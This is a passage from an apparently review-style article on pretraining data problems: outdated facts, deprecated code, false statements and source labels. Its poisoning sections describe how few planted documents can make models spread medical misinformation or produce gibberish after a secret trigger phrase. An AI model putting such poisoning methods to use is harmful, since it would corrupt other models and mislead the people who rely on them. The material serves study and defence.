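Developers often update a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. An early experiment suggested that this does not fully make up for pretraining data from the wrong period. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained four models with 1.5 billion parameters each, using a different version of C4 for each model. The versions ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each model on examples from different years for five tasks involving news, Twitter posts and scientific papers, and tested it on examples from every year.

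Scores fell by an average of 2.8 points for each year between the fine-tuning data and the test data. They fell by 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test data, even though the models were fine-tuned on examples from the relevant period. The pretraining effect would add up to about 4 points over a decade if it stayed constant. It was close to zero in models of 20 million parameters, so small test runs could miss it. The experiment does not show how large the effect is in models far bigger than 1.5 billion parameters.

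### Deprecated code

Outdated facts are easier to study in code, because software documentation records when each change happened. Developers deprecate a function when they want programmers to stop using it, usually because they plan to remove it. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, once offered `torch.gels()` for fitting a line or plane to data. Its developers deprecated `torch.gels()` in favour of `torch.lstsq()` in August 2019, and `torch.lstsq()` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq()` in June 2021.

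Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 replacements of deprecated calls from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 functions in public code that used either the old or the new call, cut each function off just before the call, and had seven models write the next line. The models ranged from one with 350 million parameters to GPT-3.5. When a model wrote one of the two calls, it wrote the deprecated one 25% to 37% of the time.

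The surrounding code mattered far more than the choice of model. The models used the deprecated call in 70% to 90% of cases when the original function had used it, and in 9% to 18% when the function had used the new call. Old calls tend to occur among other old code, and a model trained to predict the next token learns to continue in the same style. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of old and new code in the test, and is a poor measure of how often a programmer starting a new project would get a deprecated call.

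Models had the most trouble avoiding deprecated functions when the replacements were used in almost the same way. Many PyTorch functions, such as `lstsq`, only moved to a new module, so the surrounding code gave few clues about which version to call. The models chose deprecated PyTorch calls about 50% to 70% of the time.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*. They took code in which the original programmer had chosen the new call and sampled five completions per example from three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They collected over 7,000 cases in which a model produced the deprecated call at least once. They then tried eight methods of unlearning, which means training a model to stop producing particular outputs. The best removed most deprecated calls with limited damage to other abilities, but calls deprecated after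 a model's training cutoff were considerably harder to remove, possibly because the model had seen them only as recommended code.

Outdated library versions can be a security risk. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and asked them to name the library versions their code needed. The models mostly chose versions 9 to 31 months older than their knowledge cutoffs. Among the tasks with a stated version, 37% to 56% included at least one version with a publicly known vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's cutoff, so the warnings could have been in its training data. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them suitable version numbers from an outside source helped substantially.

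### The case for keeping old text

Deleting old pages would reduce outdated statements, but it would also remove correct answers to questions about the past, such as what job Osei had at the time of the Leeds book fair. Code has the same problem. A programmer maintaining a PyTorch 1.8 system needs `torch.lstsq()` because that version predates its replacement.

Longpre and colleagues found that the model trained on data up to 2022 did worse on tests from Barack Obama's presidency than the models trained on older data. This loss was smaller than the loss when models trained on old data took new tests. The 2022 corpus still contained old pages, and deleting them could plausibly make the loss on old tests larger.

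*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. In one test, models had to assign the highest probability to the original wording of a missing phrase or sentence. Talkie 1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931, succeeded 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a web-trained Talkie model of the same size. But when models had to write their own answers, commercial models did better than those trained only on historical text. Training on old text evidently helps with the language and assumptions of a period, but models trained on modern text can also write about the past.

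### Dates, newest copies and retrieval

Adding dates to the training text would let a model keep both versions of a fact and learn when each applied. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) describes an early version in which researchers put the date in front of each text when training T5, a Google language model. The dates improved the model's recall of dated facts more than training on additional text alone, and reduced the computation needed to update it.

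In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) separated the periods more strictly. They pretrained small models, each on a different two-year slice of text from 2013 to 2024. For a question about a given date, their system combines predictions only from models whose training data ended by then. This eliminated up to 15% of the errors caused by using knowledge from after that date. A version with some joint training of the component models matched or beat the best single model on standard tests.

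Both methods require the date a text was written, which FineWeb's crawl dates do not show. A wrong date could teach a model that an old fact is current.

Another option is to keep only the newest copy of each page. No one appears to have tested whether this makes a model's answers more current. The closest attempt, FineWeb's deduplication across all snapshots, gave disappointing benchmark scores, but its developers did not test for outdated facts. The method also works only for versions of the same page, so it would keep a 2019 news report even if a differently worded report from 2023 had made it obsolete. An alternative is to repeat a recent source. The Pile's three copies of Wikipedia produced a sharp effective cutoff at the intended date.

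Developers can also leave the corpus alone and supply current information in the prompt. The simplest way is to state the date, but its effects are uneven. When van Adrichem and colleagues told models that it was a different year, the models said it was that year in 94.6% of tests, but the point where their verb tenses changed moved to the right year in only 1.7%.

Retrieval finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested models with the right document already in the prompt. They gave 11 models descriptions of 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023 and asked for code that used them. With a short note about the change, about three quarters of the programs at least partly adopted it, and 42.55% of those ran. With full documentation, 66.36% ran. Having the models check and revise their code also helped.

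Outdated knowledge explains only some of these failures. Among the programs that did not adopt a change, 16.4% used the old function, while 42.1% left out the required function. The models, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, are also much weaker than the best ones available now. Finding the right document can also be difficult. In *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a test of writing code for specified library versions, the coding assistant Zencoder could search the web but still failed a task that required a particular mathematical function.

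## False and contradictory statements

Amara Osei's old job title was once correct, but a corpus also contains claims that were never true. A model's false answer does not necessarily come from a false statement in its training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that pretraining leads to errors even if every training document is accurate. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays. Errors in the data may raise the rate further. Measuring the effect of false text therefore requires adding it to the training data in a controlled experiment.

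### False medical articles in the Pile

*Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Alber et al., 2025, *Nature Medicine*) describes an experiment on false medical text in training data. According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These 60 topics appeared over 14 million times in the Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false articles, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on one of the three fields with these articles, and trained models on the result. The models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

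Alber and colleagues then reduced the share of false text. For vaccines, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 false articles, and harmful content increased by 4.8%, according to Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the experiment, specifies that the increase was in harmful responses to adversarial prompts, so the figure does not show how often ordinary patients would get such answers.

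The evidence for this increase is fairly weak. In a digest for clinicians, Carew gives a p-value of 0.038, which means that if the false text had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 26 experiments. Carew also notes that the researchers used only one training dataset.

On five medical benchmarks, the altered models did about as well as the unaltered ones. Such benchmarks mostly test whether a model can recall medical knowledge and reason with it. They don't measure how often a model makes false claims in its own words. A false belief about vaccines can lower a score only if a question depends on that belief.

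Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. The estimate uses 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so it assumes that the share of false text determines its effect.

### When the number of documents matters more than the share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of planted documents in the training data can be a poor guide to their effect. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random points. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to vary the share without changing the model size. With three random seeds per setting,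 they trained 72 models.

The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the phrase raised the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, which gives these shares:

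| Parameters | Training tokens | Share in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

By comparison, random tokens that made up 20% of a corpus did little harm in the experiment by Ru and colleagues.

Souly and colleagues also resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Planted text made up 0.1% to 5% of the data, and success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. Both behaviours are narrow, and neither is a false belief. The trigger phrases were presumably rare or absent elsewhere in the corpus, so the models had little other text from which to learn a different response.

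The result matters for anyone who audits a corpus by estimating its error rate. Suppose a corpus of 260 million documents contains 250 with the same fault. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of finding any of the 250. If the corpus grows tenfold and the number of faulty documents stays the same, the error rate falls to a tenth, but the effect on the model may not change. Auditors would learn more by searching for particular phrases or claims and counting the documents that contain them.

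### True and false versions of one fact

Most false claims in pretraining data appear alongside true claims that contradict them. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the ratio of true to false statements while continuing the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The statements covered 52 subjects, such as the capital of France. Each fact had a true version and one plausible false version, written in styles ranging from news reports to forum posts.

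| False share of the statements | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

When half the statements were false, the models gave the false version less than half the time, probably because they had already learned the true facts in their original pretraining. About a quarter to a third of answers typically matched neither version. The models' preferences often changed abruptly after long periods of stability. Churina and colleagues used only these statements in the additional training, so their results don't show how many false documents would have the same effect in an ordinary corpus.

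*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, after training on documents about 40 false facts, believed 8% of them with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. In contrast, Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents reliably taught models to respond to a trigger. The likely reason is that a false fact has to displace something the model already knows, while a trigger has no established meaning.

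An absolute count is therefore most useful for phrases that rarely occur elsewhere. For a disputed fact, an auditor also needs to know how many documents give the true version. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) similarly reports that a model was more likely to recall a fact correctly if the fact appeared more often in its pretraining data.

The medical experiment suggests that false text can have some effect even when it is heavily outnumbered. If the Pile's medical documents were spread evenly over the 60 topics, each topic would account for about 0.075% of the corpus, or 75 times the share of the false vaccine articles. The comparison is rough because some topics are much more common than others.

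### Scattered errors and a repeated error

Suppose 100 web pages state when the invented publisher was founded. Forty give the correct year, 1987, and 60 are wrong. The wrong pages could give different years, or they could all have copied the same mistake.

| | Scattered errors | One repeated error |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with 1987 | 40 | 40 |
| Pages with a wrong year | 5 for each of 12 years | 60 for 1978 |
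| Probability of 1987 | 40% | 40% |
| Probability of the most common wrong year | 5% | 60% |
| Most probable answer | 1987 | 1978 |

The probabilities are for a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training text. In both cases 60% of the pages give a wrong year, but the most probable answer is wrong only when those pages repeat the same error. A program that samples answers according to their probabilities would give a wrong year 60% of the time in either case.

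Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favour correct answers by more than these frequencies imply. In the main experiment, Krestnikov trained models of 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. The measure was

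share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(false solution *i*))

The sum covers every wrong solution the error-generating program could have written. Each problem had one correct and one wrong solution, so a model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50%.

At 86 million parameters, the model slightly favoured correct solutions over random errors, with the correct solutions having a share of 59.0%. Against the consistent false rule, their share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions in either corpus.

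Models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on a larger set of problems, gave a similar result. The correct share was about 55% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with a consistent rule. The share fell to 43% to 45% when a digit in the problem determined the error, so that the model could learn to predict it. Krestnikov could not tell whether these models favoured the false system or were just less confident in the correct answer. The 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution a higher probability than the error that the digit determined.

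Studies often compare the correct answer with only one wrong answer, which makes the preference for truth look much stronger. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution won 87.4% of such comparisons. In the publisher example, 1987 would beat each wrong year in a one-on-one comparison, even though most of the pages are wrong. After switching to the new measure, Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that models reject a false system more strongly when it takes more information to describe.

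Models are more likely to adopt a consistent error when it is more common. The small models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Consistency is not the only factor, because the 86-million-parameter model still preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of pairs when a false rule altered only the first multiplication in each problem. The experiments used artificial mathematics, where wrong answers are much easier to list than in ordinary prose.

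### Cues about the source

A model could also favour a claim because of its source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models contradictory passages in the prompt. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference.

This experiment tested how models use a prompt, not how they learn from contradictory training text. But Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models facing conflicting knowledge followed the more formal or polished text. A well-written false article might therefore have more influence than a carelessly written one.

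### When a false answer changes a decision

A model that gives a false answer to a direct question does not always act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matching models on the same text with the correct capitals for comparison. The models had 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, although the largest used only 3 billion per token.

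After 1,000 false statements per fact, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct tests. Tian and Rizoiu then used a game in which a simple program had to find a country's capital among eight cities by asking the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The program followed a fixed rule, so its choice changed only if the model's answers changed. Training on the false statements increased the program's choices of the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

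The program also made other mistakes more often. With Gemma 2 9B, choices of the false capital rose from 3.1% to 13.4%, but overall accuracy fell further, from 88.1% to 61.7%. Some of the model's answers still fitted the true capital while others fitted the false one, and this mixture can lead the program to choose a third city.

Correct direct answers did not always lead to correct decisions either. After 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the program switched from the true capital to the false one.

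Tian and Rizoiu found a similar case in which posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires used an accurate number in a false claim. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them for allegedly lighting fires on purpose.

When asked to write about the fires, Qwen3.5 models trained on 100 passages from the posts, mixed with neutral text, claimed that police had arrested people for arson. They did so in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text alone. The models sometimes made the claim without giving the false number. In another test, models also learned the claim from passages that described arson arrests but gave the correct figure of 24, so checking only the numbers in a corpus would miss this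 error.

Tian and Rizoiu's matched models also show how easily a drop in a benchmark score can be misread as an effect of false training data. Qwen3.5 9B scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU after learning false capitals, but the matching model trained on true capitals lost almost as much. The 0.31-point difference between them was well within the range of chance, so most of the loss came from the extra training rather than the false statements.

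### What later training removes

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers normally train it further to follow instructions and give better answers, a stage called post-training. Kalai and colleagues point to evidence that several post-training methods reduce false answers, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A popular myth in the corpus may therefore have little effect on the finished model.

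*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) supports this reply with a more direct method. It fine-tuned four models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 1,611 false claims, labelled as false and paired with fact-checkers' corrections. The claims and corrections made up 5% of the training set, which was mostly ordinary questions and answers. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by an average of 12.4 percentage points. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84% of new false claims about health but only 65% of those in other fields.

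Other errors are harder to remove. According to TechSpot, instruction tuning and prompt changes did not repair Alber and colleagues' medical models. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained their models on the correct capitals, the models' direct answers recovered but their decisions in the game did not. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour they planted would survive post-training, but they cite an earlier study in which similar gibberish behaviour survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

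Obscure errors may also survive because few people know to correct them. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) asked five instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 235 billion parameters, 59 questions whose answers depended on an official correction to an EU law. Of the 295 answers, 168 gave neither the original nor the corrected version. Of the other 127, 45% gave the uncorrected version. For example, all five models described a test for plastics in contact with food as optional, as in the original text, although the corrected law requires it.

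A rate of 45% is close to what guessing between the two versions would produce, so it does not show that the models had learned the errors. In a separate test, a model trained on legal text was no more likely to prefer the uncorrected wording than the general model it was based on. An AI model also did almost all of the checking in the study. No one appears to have compared how many common and obscure false claims survive the same post-training.

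### Finding contradictions in tables and text

A database engineer could detect the publisher's conflicting founding years with a rule that allows only one per company. Rows with 1987 and 1978 would break this rule, just as one postal code in two states breaks a rule in Ilyas and Chu's tax records. The engineer could then look up the correct year. Pretraining has no such step, so the model learns a probability for each year.

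Even when a model sees both versions together, it may not pick the corrected one. Gracia showed the five models the original and corrected passages from each law and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected passage 53.4% of the time, and much more often when labels and dates identified the correction.

A knowledge graph, which stores facts as fixed relations between things, can be used like a database rule. Alber and colleagues used one to check the medical claims in a model's answers. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, reports that the method detected 91.9% of the harmful content. About a fifth of the passages it flagged were false alarms. The method checks answers after training and does not repair the corpus. It works only for the kinds of claim that the graph covers.

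Comparing documents with each other can't reveal an error when the corpus contains only the false version. Gracia searched a public collection of EU laws used to train legal models and could test 2,082 passages that officials had corrected. The collection still had the wrong wording for 1,989 of them, and the files Gracia checked contained no correction notices. A search for contradictions within the collection would have found no corrected version to compare with those passages.

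## Missing source labels

A reader who finds two founding years for the invented publisher can check where each comes from, and may trust a trade directory more than an anonymous forum post. A language model usually can't do this, because developers train it on a page's text without the web address, author or type of page. In a database, these would be missing values. Developers often have at least the address, because corpora such as FineWeb store it alongside the text.

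### Guessing the source

Without a label, a model has to infer the source from the writing. *Steerable by Design* (2026) illustrates this with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. If *f* is the source, the probability of the next token is

*p*(next token | text so far) = Σ *p*(next token | text so far, *f*) × *p*(*f* | text so far)

where the sum runs over all possible sources. Suppose that directory pages give the publisher's founding year as 1987 in 90% of cases, and forum posts in 30%. A model that considers both sources equally likely gives 1987 a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. If a few chatty sentences make the forum 90% likely, the probability of 1987 falls to 36%. With a label that names the directory, the model doesn't need to guess the source, and the probability is 90%.

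Without a source label, a model has to guess a document's source from its text, which is hardest at the start. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, adding pages of shuffled words to the training data eventually helped a 330-million-parameter model, but not on the first token of a page, where the model can't yet tell whether the words will be in order.

### Measuring stored facts in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a label helps a model store facts. They invented people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program turned each person's facts into six sentences in random order, with 50 possible templates for each fact, so a model could see the same facts many times in different words. They call each appearance of a person's facts an exposure.

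They measured knowledge in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. For *N* people and a model with *P* parameters, the capacity in bits per parameter is

capacity = [*N* log₂(*N*₀ / e^(name loss)) + *N* log₂(*S*₀ / e^(fact loss))] / *P*

Here *N*₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and *S*₀ is the number of possible combinations of facts (about 2.1 × 10¹⁴). One loss is the model's total loss over the tokens of a person's name, and the other is its total loss over the tokens of their facts, each averaged over all people. Both exclude the template words, which contain no knowledge about anyone.

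A model that can only guess among all combinations has a fact loss of ln *S*₀, so the second term is zero. A model that knows every fact has a fact loss of zero, so the second term is log₂ *S*₀, or 47.6 bits, per person. With one million people, the names add about 7 bits per person, for a total of roughly 55 million bits.

After 1,000 exposures per person, models of one million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter at best. At that rate, a model with 27 million parameters could store the facts about all one million people. After 100 exposures per person, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

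### Adding junk biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven eighths of the training tokens junk. The junk was biographies of 100 million other invented people, written in ordinary prose. Each of these people appeared about once or less on average. The model still saw each useful biography 100 times, so training took eight times as long. A shortage of useful text therefore could not explain any loss of capacity.

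| Junk in the training text | Exposures per useful person | Capacity for useful facts, relative to 100 exposures without junk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% |
| 100 million people | 100 | As little as 5% |
| 100 million people | 300 | About 33% |
| 100 million people | 600 | About 67% |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | About 77% |
| 100 million people, with a label on useful biographies | 100 | About 50% |
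| 100 million people, with a label on useful biographies | 300 | About 100% |
| 1,000 people, repeated very often | 100 | 100% |

The label was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. It reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, although nothing in the training data indicated that the token marked useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can automatically detect which sources are rich in knowledge and learn more from them. They compare the token to "wikipedia.org" placed before every Wikipedia paragraph.

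A likely explanation is that training without labels pushes the model to memorise every biography, and the adjustments for people who never appear again disrupt facts it has already stored. With labels, the model can learn specific facts from the labelled text and only general patterns from the rest. This would also explain why the 1,000 repeated people did no harm, since a model can soon memorise such a small group and then needs little further adjustment.

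Mohri and colleagues give a mathematical version of this idea for a much simpler model, a matrix of limited rank that performs several tasks. If the tasks have completely separate inputs and the rank is high enough, the model can perform all of them as well as possible. With a lower rank, it loses some accuracy. A source label could help separate the inputs when the wording does not.

The factor of 20 probably doesn't carry over to web text. The useful and junk biographies used the same templates, so without the token a model could tell them apart only by recognising the names. On the web, a product listing rarely looks like an encyclopedia article. The token also separated useful text from junk perfectly, which no web address does. Finally, the junk biographies counted as junk because each person appeared so rarely, not because the text was false or badly written. On the web, a fact that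 appears once may be the one a user needs.

### Web addresses in pretraining

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested source labels on real text. Its method, MeCo, puts a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document and computes the loss only on the document. For the last 10% of training, the model trains on documents without labels so that it also works on prompts that have none.

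A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so training with labels took a third less data, but validation loss did not improve. The method also raised average scores in models of 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and on three different web corpora. Gao and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so the consistency of these gains is better evidence than the size of any one of them.

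A model that saw labels throughout training, with no final phase without them, averaged only 50.3 when tested without labels. Mixing 10% unlabelled documents into the whole run raised the average to 56.4, slightly less than saving them for the end.

The labels helped even when they had no meaning. When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, the average was still 56.7. With labels that gave only the ending of the address, such as "org", the average was lower, at 56.2. This suggests that the labels helped by showing which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether the model then gives more weight to useful groups, as Allen-Zhu and Li propose, or simply organises what it learns by group, regardless of quality.

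A developer can also put a real source name in the prompt. With no worked examples in the prompt, the 1.6B model scored 54.7 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Adding a trivia site's address raised the score to 60.9, and adding 4chan's address lowered it to 53.6. 4chan is a forum known for offensive posts.

### When labels fail to help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. A model trained with full web addresses as labels needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, but only when each test prompt included five worked examples. With those prompts, final test scores averaged 47.8 with addresses and 46.7 without. When the prompts had no examples, the averages were almost equal, at 46.9 and 46.7.

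MeCo's own schedule gave no improvement in this study. Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in data, models or test software may be responsible. Adding a quality score to the address also removed the benefit and left the model slightly worse than one trained without labels.

An experiment with artificial languages helps explain why prompt length matters. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sequences from 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. The labels revealed none, some or all of the choices, and half of the training sequences had no label. They then gave the models the start of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether the models completed it grammatically.

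| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 3 of 5 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Models trained with detailed labels were poor at working out the grammar from a few tokens, probably because the labels had so often made this unnecessary. Longer prompts gave them enough evidence, and the models that had seen three of the five choices then did slightly better than those trained without labels. Average loss improved only if the test sequences also had labels. This kind of training could therefore work worst when a user asks a short question without a label or examples.

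### Address, topic and quality labels

The first comparison by Fan and colleagues found no benefit from topic or quality labels. *Beyond URLs*, a follow-up by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), found that such labels help if they are detailed enough. The models had the same size and architecture, and the table gives their average scores on nine benchmarks.

| Label before each document | Average score |
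|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Site name only | 47.2 |
| Path within the site only | 46.9 |
| Quality score in whole points | 46.6 |
| Quality score in tenths of a point | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, from 576 fixed combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, described freely by a language model | 47.3 |
| The same five meaningless tokens on every document | 47.1 |

In the last row, five tokens that were identical on every document produced 40% of the gain from full addresses, even though they contain no information about the source. The model's attention to these tokens differed between good and bad documents, so it may have used them to record the quality it inferred from the text. Some of the benefit of labels may therefore come from the extra token positions at the start of a document.

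The web address is also the easiest label to obtain, because the crawler has already recorded it. When Gao and colleagues instead labelled each document with a short topic written by a language model, the benchmark average was 56.6, practically the same as with site names, but writing the topics took about as much computing as training the 1.6B model.

Developers of larger models have begun to use such labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 11 billion active parameters, trained on documents that began with labels for their content type, language, domain and source. The developers first trained the model to predict both the labels and the text, and later computed the loss only on the text.

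### Labels and competing answers

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether source labels help a model choose between conflicting statements, which benchmark averages don't show. They used facts that differ between countries, such as which agency publishes the census. They trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without the address, country and continent of each article. They asked each of 1,700 questions twice, naming a different country in the prompt each time, and counted how often a model's preference moved towards the right answer for both countries.

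The three-billion-parameter model succeeded in 21.4% of pairs when trained without labels and 24.1% when trained with them. The one-billion-parameter model succeeded in 6.0% and 7.8%, respectively. Most of the ability to switch therefore came from naming the country in the prompt, and labels in pretraining added only two or three percentage points.

In a separate test of how well the models predicted news text, the address alone provided nearly all the benefit of the three labels. But when Mukherjee and colleagues left out all articles from one continent, the models became worse at predicting news from that continent, with or without labels.

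Models can still draw on an unreliable source after an explicit warning about it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised two documents after being told to ignore the unreliable one. That document still influenced about 32% to 43% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 9% to 24% by Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the document pair. The test covered prompts, not pretraining data, and newer models may do better, but it shows that recognising a poor source and disregarding it are separate skills.

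### Labelling instead of deleting

In one direct comparison, labelling worked at least as well as deletion. Gao and colleagues trained another 1.6B model on the 70% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest. It averaged 56.0, compared with 56.7 for the model trained with addresses. However, the same classifier had already removed the worst pages from the corpus, so the result applies only to mediocre pages.

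How much a developer should delete also depends on compute. *FLUX* reports that a pipeline with only address and language filters kept about 70% more text than two standard pipelines but produced worse models. Mohri and colleagues found that larger models eventually did better when trained on unfiltered text. They estimate that the same would happen with a web corpus of 240 trillion tokens after about 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs. Neither study used labels, so nobody knows how far labels would lower that threshold.

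Labelling is most attractive when a source varies in quality. Deleting a whole forum because many of its posts are poor also removes the good ones, and *FLUX* found that deleting individual lines kept more text and produced better models than deleting whole documents. Deletion also depends on judging each page correctly, whereas labelling a page with its web address does not. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), adding errors to the labels that decided what to remove made filtering substantially worse.

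Some harmful text may also be worth keeping with a warning. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) rated web text for harmfulness and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. They fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The model pretrained on everything complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the one pretrained only on the safest text. Maini and colleagues argue that the second model had never learned to recognise harmful material.

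The rate fell to about 8% when they rewrote harmful text with explanations, added examples of refusals and moral lessons, and marked the remaining unsafe passages with a special token. When they introduced the token only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. The token marks harmful content, not its source, but the comparison suggests that labels work better if the model sees them from the start.

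A source label cannot replace deletion when the problem is in the passage itself. A model can still memorise a password or medical record from a labelled page. A label also doesn't reduce the weight of a page with thousands of copies, or prevent a loss spike caused by one repeated token. Labelling a page with its web address doesn't identify mistakes on a site that is usually reliable, such as the uncorrected passages in the EU's own collection of laws.

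Source labels may help with some false claims but not others. Mohri and colleagues expect enough pages with the wrong capital of France to teach a model the wrong capital, however large the model is. If most of those pages come from a few recognisable sites, labels could let the model connect the claim with those sites and give the right answer elsewhere. Labels would help less if the pages were scattered across thousands of ordinary sites, because a page's address would then be a poor clue to whether its claim is true. None of these studies compared a model pretrained on labelled false claims with one pretrained after the claims were deleted, so deleting or correcting a known falsehood remains the safer choice.

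## Accurate text that still changes behaviour

A pretraining corpus also contains text that breaks no database rule but still changes what a model does. Suppose the invented publisher puts a chapter of a virology textbook online. The chapter is well formed, unique, current and true, and its web address shows who published it. A model trained on it may still learn something its developer would rather leave out.

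### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether a model stays ignorant of dangerous biology if its training text leaves the subject out. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each and varied only the filtering. A language model first compiled a list of technical terms from papers on biology that people could misuse. The strong filter removed documents with at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of documents in the main corpus and 9.4% in a final 50-billion-token stage. In that final stage, a weaker filter passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared about half of them.

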